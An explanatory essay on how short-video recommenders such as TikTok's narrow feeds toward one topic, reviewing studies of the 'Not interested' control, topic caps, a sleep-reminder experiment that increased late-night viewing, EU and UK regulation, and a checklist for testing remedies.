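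Girls who watch a lot of TikTok may be unhappier with their bodies than girls who watch little because of differences in temperament or family life. Researchers learn more by following each girl over time and checking whether she feels worse than usual after watching more than usual. One study in the review by Griffiths and colleagues did this with 229 Belgian girls over about nine months and found no effect in either direction, but it was far too small to rule one out. Another study followed 252 female students for nine weeks. Those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive diets. This is consistent with existing eating problems influencing what people watch, but the analysis did not separate changes within a person from differences between people.

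Even in a good study of this kind, a bad month can look like an effect of the feed, since a breakup could change both what someone watches and how she feels. Random assignment removes this problem. A platform could limit the share of one topic for a randomly chosen half of the users who see a lot of it, as Facebook did in its trial on borderline nudity, and then measure mood, sleep and eating as well as engagement. Taking videos away is also easier to justify than giving harmful ones to people at risk. To separate the effect of repetition from that of content, a third group would receive as many of the videos as the unrestricted users, but over a longer period.

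Such a trial should recruit vulnerable people specifically. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, each group needs about 16/d² people. Suppose a narrow feed harms one user in ten by half a standard deviation and leaves the others unaffected. The average harm is then 0.05 standard deviations, and a trial of all users would need about 6,400 people per group. A trial limited to the susceptible tenth would need about 64 per group. Existing evidence suggests recruiting people with eating disorders, teenagers who already dislike their bodies, and girls with depressive symptoms, though nobody has yet shown that narrowing affects them more than it affects others.

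The fitness viewer can run a smaller randomized test on herself, provided she has no history of disordered eating. Each evening for six weeks, she would toss a coin to choose between her usual feed and a second account that shows little fitness content, and watch for the same length of time on either. She would rate her mood and her feelings about her body before she starts, when she stops and the next morning. Because the choice is random, a bad day at work can't affect which feed she watches. If she feels worse after the fitness feed, something in it is affecting her, and she could then repeat the test with the same fitness videos spread among other videos.

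## Changing the loop and checking that it worked

If the coin-toss test shows that the fitness feed makes the viewer feel worse, she will want to see less of it. She can start with the app's own controls, some of which researchers have tested on TikTok. Bigger changes are up to the platform, or to a government that can make the platform act.

### Skipping and "Not interested"

Kaplan and colleagues tested TikTok's controls with accounts that were each assigned one topic: cooking, fitness or sports betting. On each account, they searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. They then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the others. Cooking and betting each filled 44.5 percent of their accounts' feeds, and fitness filled 38 percent. On accounts where the researchers skipped every video, cooking filled 8.5 percent of the feed, and fitness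 and betting filled 1.5 percent each.

To test each control from the same starting point, the researchers cloned accounts. They recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok about what an account had watched, then sent the same data on behalf of new accounts. When they checked four clones, the amount of cooking content in the clones' feeds was statistically indistinguishable from the amount in the original's.

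They then had clones of a cooking account react to cooking videos in different ways, with two clones for each reaction:

| What the clones did with cooking videos | Cooking share of their next 400 videos |
|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Tapped "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no history. In the study's main runs, accounts watched each video on the topic before tapping "Not interested", so the tap must have had a stronger effect than the watching.

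The table covers one test on one topic. In fifteen further runs, five per topic, skipping and tapping "Not interested" both made the topic appear less over time. "Not interested" worked better than skipping in three of the five runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for betting. In the other runs, skipping worked about as well.

The researchers also tested what happens when a user returns to a topic. After 200 videos of skipping or tapping, one account carried on as before while its twin started watching every video on the topic again. They counted a "relapse" if the twin received significantly more of these videos over the next 200.

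| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* reports that unwanted topics may return "within minutes after stopping" use of the button. The study doesn't show this, because the accounts where the topic returned had also gone back to watching it. The paper's abstract makes this an easy mistake, since it says that topics returned once accounts ceased to indicate disinterest. To test whether the button's effect wears off by itself, the study would need a third twin account that stopped tapping the button and skipped cooking videos as it would any others.

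A ranker that shows more cooking videos to someone who has started watching them again is behaving normally, and a person who had changed their mind would want it to. But for someone trying to give up betting, the same response could turn one bad evening into a feed full of odds and tips. The lower count for betting is only mildly reassuring, because each account received 200 videos, and a twin that received 14 betting videos while the other account received 4 would not have counted as a relapse.

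### Why people say the controls fail

For *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about videos they couldn't get rid of. Nine scrolled past such videos quickly, which was usually the weaker signal in Kaplan's tests. Only two used "Not interested", which users have to find in the share menu or by holding a finger on the video.

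One man traced a long run of videos about antibiotics to one search a friend had made on his phone. Another participant filtered out words such as "wedding" and "bride" but still got wedding videos with other hashtags. Blocking creators didn't help either, because the next video on the topic came from someone else. Vera and Ghosh call this experience "algorithmic persistence".

The interviewers recruited people by asking what they were trying to avoid, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is. The interviews are also compatible with Kaplan's results. Skipping cut cooking videos by about half, but they still made up one in six videos, and a person who wants none will feel that the control has failed. The test accounts also marked every video on the topic, which few people would have the patience to do.

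Newer controls let users name a topic instead of rejecting its videos one at a time. TikTok (2025) introduced AI-powered keyword filters and described its topic settings, which "won't eliminate any topics entirely" but can change how often they appear. Netsafe's *Control your scroll*, a leaflet about TikTok, also lists refreshing the feed as an option. An expert interviewed by the Mozilla Foundation doubts that refreshing has a lasting effect. He says it deletes none of TikTok's data and brings in new topics for a while before the old ones return. Researchers could check this by refreshing one of two cloned accounts and comparing their feeds.

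Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a page where users can read an AI-written summary of the topics the app associates with them and type in what they want more or less of. The page covered only short videos at first, but since June 2026 it has also covered the main feed and the Explore page. The announcement doesn't say how much a topic declines when someone asks for less of it. The summary would still show the fitness viewer part of the ranker's estimate of her, which is missing from her activity log. She could save a copy before and after each change. Meta's *User Control* also lists custom feeds on Threads, its text-based app, where users choose the topics or people themselves.

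Adding topics may work better than removing one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Train Your TikTok* advises searching for a neglected interest and following one or two accounts that cover it. In the gardening example, this would give the ranker the reactions it lacks. The advice is untested, but it suggests that Kaplan's results may understate what a person can do, because the test accounts had no new interest to replace the old one.

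### Caps, penalties and rotation

A platform can limit repetition without any action from the user. Since autumn 2023, YouTube has restricted how often it recommends certain videos to teenagers because they may be harmful when watched many times in a row, even if a single one may be harmless. YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens* lists six categories of these videos, up from three at the start. They include videos that idealise particular fitness levels or body weights, show intimidation or give bad financial advice. The document has no figures on whether teenagers now see fewer of these videos or feel any better.

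Better measurements come from tests of limits on other material. Kuaishou's limit on recycled clips did not reduce watch time, and Facebook's trial limit on borderline nudity slightly increased interactions. Neither test limited posts about an ordinary hobby, which a user may want to see often.

A platform can set a fixed cap on each topic or re-rank the list with a penalty for repeats. Suppose a feed has five places. The fitness videos score 1.00, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, two gardening videos score 0.75 and 0.70, and a cooking video scores 0.65. (These numbers are invented.)

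| Rule | Videos shown | Total of the original scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores only | Five fitness | 4.50 |
| At most two per topic | Two fitness, two gardening, one cooking | 4.05 |
| Subtract 0.1 for each earlier video on the same topic | Three fitness, one gardening, one cooking | 4.25 |

The cap guarantees variety but lowers the total score by 10 percent. The penalty lowers it by about 6 percent and lets a strong interest keep more places. Both losses are probably overstated, because the fifth fitness video is scored as if she hadn't just watched four. In the earlier satiation example, alternating two topics even raised average enjoyment, though Kuaishou's fatigue-aware ranker produced only small gains with real users.

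Both rules depend on how the platform labels topics. If it treats yoga, running and weightlifting as separate topics, a cap of two per topic still allows six fitness videos. The rules also don't change the ranker's estimate of her interest in fitness, so fitness could quickly fill the feed again if the platform dropped the rules.

Zhao, Adomavicius and colleagues, in *Toward Better Interactions in Recommender Systems*, tested two other ways of reordering recommendations on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. "Cycling" moved a film down the list after the site had shown it to a user three times. "Serpentining" spread the best matches over several pages, so that the first page held the films ranked 1st, 5th, 9th and so on, and the second held those ranked 2nd, 6th, 10th and so on.

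Users were more active with serpentining and with cycling between visits, and they were not significantly more likely to leave the experiment's recommender. When films changed places during a visit, activity rose but more people left. Users found the reordered lists fresher but less accurate. Combining the two methods worked less well than using either alone. The experiment tested repeated films rather than repeated topics. Its volunteers had all rated at least 15 films, so casual users might react differently.

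Exploration and breaks are harder to judge. The benefit of exploration depends on what the ranker learns from it. Woolley and Sharif found that breaks can make users less drawn to a topic. One platform inserted a break that unintentionally also worked as exploration.

### The sleep reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, the app raised these clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed, so it directly changed at most about one of the 400 videos the app recommends to a typical user each day. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang compare 100,000 of these users with 100,000 whose feeds had no boost.

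The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, but that week late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the boosted group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Only 18.5 percent of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference, late-night use rose by about 93 percent among the people who received one because of the boost.

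The effects outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared, and late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues argue that the reminders retrained the ranker. They say it had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and had shown them too few celebrity videos to correct the estimate. The ranker then used reactions to the boosted clips to choose later videos. After the campaign, the boosted group's feeds contained a slightly larger share of games, anime and sports and a smaller share of books and news. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had already appeared alongside celebrity videos in users' feeds.

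The researchers compared this explanation with several others:

| Other explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The clips were a novelty | Extra viewing centres on the clips and ends with them | Viewing rose in many categories and stayed higher for weeks |
| The clips persuaded people to value late-night viewing more | The effect fades as people forget the message | Late-night use was still higher after eight weeks |
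| The clips advertised celebrities | People watch more of the celebrity-related videos they are shown | They watched more of what they were shown in nearly every category, with no clear link to celebrities |
| The clips made people fonder of the app | Live-stream viewing rises too | It did not change |

Novelty and persuasion alone therefore can't easily explain the results. Random assignment also makes it clear that the campaign raised use, but the evidence that it did so by retraining the ranker is weaker.

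The changes in the feed were tiny. Celebrity entertainment made up 2.03 percent of recommendations in the control group and about 2.04 percent in the boosted group over the next eight weeks. Even if the whole change came from the people who saw a reminder because of the boost, celebrity entertainment would have made up only about 2.10 percent of their recommendations. The theory predicts the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between these users and the heaviest viewers were not statistically significant.

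The late nights could also have caused the changes in the feed. This ranker uses the time of day, so people who stay up until three may get more games and anime. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help rule this out. Habit is another possibility, since a few late nights could have shifted people's bedtimes. But then it is odd that they didn't also watch more live streams.

Whatever the mechanism, a platform can't assume that a reminder to stop watching will reduce watching. If the researchers are right, a pause screen outside the feed would be safer than a reminder video, because it gives the ranker no new video to learn from. A platform that prefers reminder videos could exclude reactions to them from its training data.

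### What governments require of ranking

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including through ranking (Article 34), and to reduce them with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures (Article 35). They must also offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user (Article 38). The Act doesn't limit how much of a feed one topic may fill.

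The EU's main case on repetition is against TikTok. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. It wanted TikTok to introduce effective breaks, disable infinite scroll over time and adapt its ranker. Preliminary findings on the protection of minors followed in July, according to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

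In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (6 November 2026), the European Commission argues that endless similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image can harm users' mental health. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials described the case as the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking.

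The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports these demands and TikTok's reply that the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok had called the February findings "categorically false". TikTok can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of annual revenue.

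Removing viewing time would address a cause of narrowing, as Jamie and colleagues' test accounts showed, but it wouldn't prevent a narrow feed for someone who likes and follows only fitness accounts. The Commission also considers "Not interested" ineffective at reducing harmful recommendations, which seems to contradict Kaplan's results. Both could be right, because the button may work for accounts that use it constantly but make little difference across a population that rarely uses it.

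Britain's rules are more specific about content but apply only to children. The regulator Ofcom's codes under the Online Safety Act have been in force since July 2025. Under these codes, services with risky recommender systems should keep pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and should leave out or push down other harmful content, such as bullying. Large services should also let children give negative feedback on what they are shown.

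New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict feeds ranked with a minor's personal data unless a parent consents. A federal appeals court left most of California's law in place in September 2025. These laws regulate personalisation rather than repetition, and a chronological feed can also be narrow.

Courts can also pressure platforms through damages. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their apps and awarded damages to a young woman. Such a verdict doesn't require a particular ranking method, but it gives companies a financial reason to change theirs.

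### A checklist for testing a remedy

The usual test gives a change to one random group of users and compares them with a group that doesn't get it. When the ranker learns from users' reactions to the change, that comparison mixes the direct effect of the change with the effect of what the ranker learned. A third group can separate the two. Its users also get the change, but the platform excludes their reactions to it from the ranker's training and from the viewing history the ranker uses to choose their next videos.

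Suppose a platform tests a sleep reminder this way and records average late-night use (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Minutes per night |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 30 |
| Reminder, ranker doesn't learn from it | 28 |
| Reminder, ranker learns from it | 34 |

The reminder cut viewing by two minutes, and the ranker's response added six. A test without the middle group would show only the net rise of four minutes, and the platform might wrongly conclude that reminders make people stay up. The control group also needs protection from the ranker's response to the treated group. In the Chinese experiment, both groups shared a ranker, so what it learned from the boosted group could have influenced everyone's feed and made the measured effect too small.

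| What to check | How to check it | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Measure for at least two months, including several weeks after the change ends | Treating a first-week effect as permanent, or missing a delayed one |
| The ranker's own response | Include a group whose ranker doesn't learn from the change | Blaming or crediting users for what the ranker did |
| Topic share | Label at least 200 recommended videos per person in each period, without looking at the dates | Mistaking less viewing, or more variety across users, for a broader feed |
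| Stated satisfaction | Ask for ratings after randomly chosen videos and again the next day | Counting more watch time as proof that people are happier |
| The original complaint | Record sleep, mood, spending or whatever prompted the change | Broadening the feed without solving the problem |

The fitness viewer can't control what the ranker learns, but she can change how she responds to videos and measure what happens to her feed. She would label 200 videos from her feed as fitness or not, tap "Not interested" on every fitness video for two weeks, and label another 200. Then she would stop tapping, skip fitness videos as she skips others, and label 200 more a month later. If fitness made up 60 percent of her feed at the start, a fall of less than about ten percentage points could be chance. If the share falls well below 60 percent and stays down but she sleeps no better, the number of fitness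 videos was probably not what kept her up.
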